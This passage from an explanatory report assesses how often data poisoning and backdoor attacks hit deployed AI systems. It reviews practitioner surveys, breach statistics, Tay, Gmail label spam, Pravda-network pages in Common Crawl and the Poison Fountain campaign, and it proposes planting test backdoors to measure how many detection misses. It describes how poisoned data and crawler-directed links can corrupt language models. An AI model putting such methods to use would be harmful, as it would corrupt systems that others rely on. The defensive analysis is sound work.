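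That is far too little for an attack that needs 10%, but Turner and colleagues' backdoor with wrong labels and Narcissus both worked at lower rates. Some backdoors also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than the percentage. The mismatch is therefore more reason to doubt the older research on reducing accuracy than to dismiss backdoors.

The kind of data also differs. More than half of the participants worked with examples that had between 10 and 1,000 features, such as rows in a table of customers. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. An attack that is hidden by spreading faint changes over thousands of pixels has far fewer values to change in a record with 30 fields, and a false value there may look absurd to someone who knows the subject. About 38% of participants worked with such an expert. Success rates measured on photographs may therefore poorly predict how well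 attacks work on many company systems.

### Limits of the survey

The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online groups for AI practitioners. Most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The reported margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample, which this was not. A quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the main questions about access, and people with sensitive systems may have been more likely to do so.

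The survey doesn't show what checks companies applied to public data. This matters because the filters tested by Graf and colleagues removed about 94% of web pages. The researchers asked how easy it was to judge the quality of the training data, but they couldn't use the answers, which clustered around the middle of the scale.

The survey also ended before most firms used language models, and it left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A company that fine-tunes a language model today may write all its own training examples, but the model it starts from was trained mostly on public text. More companies probably now depend indirectly on data that strangers wrote.

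### Attacks that practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of the incidents they described had little to do with machine learning. These included data breaches and criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine people gave no usable description.

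Only five reports described an attack on the learning system. Three described evasion, but in two of them, both involving self-driving cars, the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two described poisoning, and one of these was too vague to interpret. In the other, a partner company's employees were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation, so they delayed or sabotaged the work. The company had chosen to rely on these employees, which gave them control of the labels. The participant said the sabotage harmed the models but gave no measurements.

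Another participant described an accident that looked like poisoning. One family of malware was so common in the training data that a new malware detector performed worse than the one before it. The cause was a badly configured filter.

The most common reason participants gave for not worrying about poisoning, mentioned 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to their data. This was a good reason for one company, which trained only on its own clinical studies, but the 2023 survey suggests that others may have overlooked where their data originally came from.

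Surveys from 2025 give very different figures. IO (2025), which sells compliance software, had a polling company question 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US in July and August of that year, and 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. IO doesn't explain in its announcement how the managers knew this, or how many of their organisations train models. Some managers may have counted false information that a chatbot found on the web as data poisoning.

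IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. In 13% of them, the breach involved a security incident on an AI model or application, and 15% of those incidents involved data poisoning. That is about 12 of the 600 organisations, or 2%. IBM counted only incidents that led to a breach, so the figure leaves out poisoning that doesn't expose any data, such as poisoning that lets spam through a filter. Only 30% of the organisations with an AI-related breach reported robust validation of their training data.

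A year later, roughly one in five breached organisations reported an attack on AI models or applications, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The most common causes were ordinary security failures. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts compromised applications, plug-ins and software interfaces at 27% and badly configured cloud services at the same share. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* lists data poisoning among the most expensive attacks on AI, but a high average cost doesn't mean there were many cases.

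### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016, learned from its conversations on Twitter, which gave users some control over its training data. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that Tay was posting abusive messages within 24 hours. They attribute this to retraining on the abuse users had sent it.

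The damage was public and Microsoft withdrew Tay, but how much of the damage came from training is less clear. Users had also discovered that Tay would repeat a sentence on command, which is no evidence that the model's weights had changed. Tay shows that strangers can ruin a system that learns from them without any checks, but it is a less certain example of data poisoning than its reputation suggests.

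Gmail was exposed because spammers could supply labels. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Huang and colleagues had expected this attack on webmail.

Bursztein did not report that any of these attempts damaged the filter. Google could see the attempts because they involved so many reports at once. A spammer planting a backdoor from a few hundred accounts would have left a much smaller trace.

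### Propaganda sites and chatbots

False information on the web can reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer may train the model on it, which changes the weights, or the chatbot may retrieve a page containing it while answering a question and repeat it. Live retrieval leaves the model unchanged. It depends on what NIST calls resource control, and the operator can stop it by blocking the website.

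News reports often use "poisoning" both for corrupting a model's training data and for planting false content that a chatbot retrieves when it answers. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, the speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page, because developers could hardly have collected it, trained a model on it and released that model in a day.

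The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, many apparently aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions research that found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. A citation shows that the chatbot retrieved a page, but not that the page was in the model's training data.

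DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for evidence that models are trained on pages from the Pravda network. It found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The exposure here comes from outsiders' ability to influence training data, and the network makes its pages easier to collect by giving crawlers a complete list of them.

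A single monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. That share could still matter, because Graf and colleagues' promotional comments had a measurable effect at half that share, at least before fine-tuning. DFRLab expects the propaganda to influence future models, especially on subjects that few other sites cover. It could not test this because the training data for the large open model it used ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

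The researchers therefore tested the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on older propaganda. They gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it could write the rest:

- It completed an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It could not complete articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
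- It could not complete articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media. Those pages load their text with a script, so Common Crawl's copies were empty. But it did complete a Chinese state broadcaster's press release, a type of page that the same network publishes as plain text.

The completed texts are good evidence that the model had trained on copies of them, possibly from other sites. They don't show that a chatbot built on this model would give the Kremlin's version when someone asked about Ukraine. The failure with Doppelgänger is harder to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without being able to recite them. Nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network's own articles changed a trained model.

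### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the source of the faulty code and text that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tracked through Common Crawl, is an open attempt to damage AI models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* reported on 12 January 2026 that people involved in developing AI had started it. One of them works for a large US technology company, according to The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The campaign asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to the faulty material. Its statement of purpose, which members of an online forum discussed in *Poison Fountain*, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about machine intelligence.

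By April its supporters wanted to be supplying a terabyte of poison per day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). But the amount offered is a poor measure of the threat, since Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Common Crawl had stored only a few hundred poisoned documents of this kind in the first half of the year.

Poison Fountain's organisers took inspiration from the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but that finding doesn't fit their method well. The backdoor relied on a trigger, which Poison Fountain's subtly incorrect code doesn't have. All the correct code in the training set dilutes the effect of these mistakes, so the poisoned code's share of the data matters.

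Like the Pravda network, the campaign relies on some control over training data, and there is no public evidence that it has damaged a trained model. Such evidence would be hard to get because large developers also run their own crawlers and rarely publish what they collect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that filtering makes commercial chatbots hard to poison, and that systems in hospitals and banks are more attractive targets because they use narrower data and fewer checks. But those systems may also take less of their data from the open web, and poison aimed at crawlers would not reach a bank that trains only on its own transactions.

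### How often poisoning happens

Public records of AI incidents can't show how exposed deployed systems are, because they contain only what someone noticed and reported. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) draws on one of the largest collections, with 7,714 incidents. Of the 6,639 that the researchers could classify, 6,297 came from databases of software flaws and 342 from a database based largely on news stories. A poisoned training set is not a software flaw, and it becomes news only if somebody finds it. The AI Incident Database, which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares with companies' rules for reporting flaws, also relies on submissions from journalists, researchers and users.

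Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) that AI security incident reporting still lacked practical standards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) noted that organisations still had no clear way to detect attacks on a model's integrity or trace who was responsible.

Surveys can be wrong in both directions. Suppose 2% of organisations have been poisoned and half of those notice, while 5% of the others wrongly believe that they were poisoned. The share that reports poisoning is then

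0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.9%,

and five out of six of these reports are mistaken. When an attack is rare, even a small rate of false reports can outnumber the real ones. This may explain part of IO's 26%, since nobody verified the answers. The two poisoning reports among 139 practitioners have the opposite weakness. If organisations notice only one attack in ten, two reports would correspond to about 20 attacks.

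There is good evidence that people try to poison deployed systems. Spammers have repeatedly tried to mislead Gmail with false labels, and activists are openly publishing poisoned data for crawlers to collect. Confirmed damage is much rarer. Tay is the clearest public case, though there is some doubt about its cause, and the evidence for the labellers' sabotage is one anonymous report. None of these cases involves a hidden backdoor that an outsider planted in a deployed model through its training data.

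A lack of known backdoor attacks is weaker evidence that they are rare than a lack of known attacks on overall accuracy would be. If a spam filter suddenly blocks a quarter of legitimate mail, users will complain, but the owner of a backdoored filter sees only an occasional spam message that got through. Most known attacks were conspicuous, involving thousands of false reports or attackers who announced what they were doing. Quieter attacks would be missing from the record even if they were common.

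An organisation could estimate how many backdoors its checks miss. Its security staff could plant harmless test backdoors in copies of the training data, without warning the people who run the checks, and count how many the checkers find. If the checkers found 5 of 20, they would probably have missed about three real backdoors for each one they had found, provided the real ones were about as hard to find as the tests.
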